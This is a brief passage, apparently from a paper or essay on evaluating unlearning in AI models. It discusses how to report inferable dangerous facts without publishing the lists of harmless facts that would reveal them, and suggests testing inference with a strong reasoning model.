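Inferable facts are the hardest group to report because a published list of harmless facts that together imply a dangerous one would show readers how to infer it. Evaluators could keep such lists private, as Li and colleagues did with their most sensitive questions, and publish only the totals. They should also test whether the strongest reasoning model available can infer the dangerous fact from the remaining ones, instead of relying on the unlearned model's own inferences.
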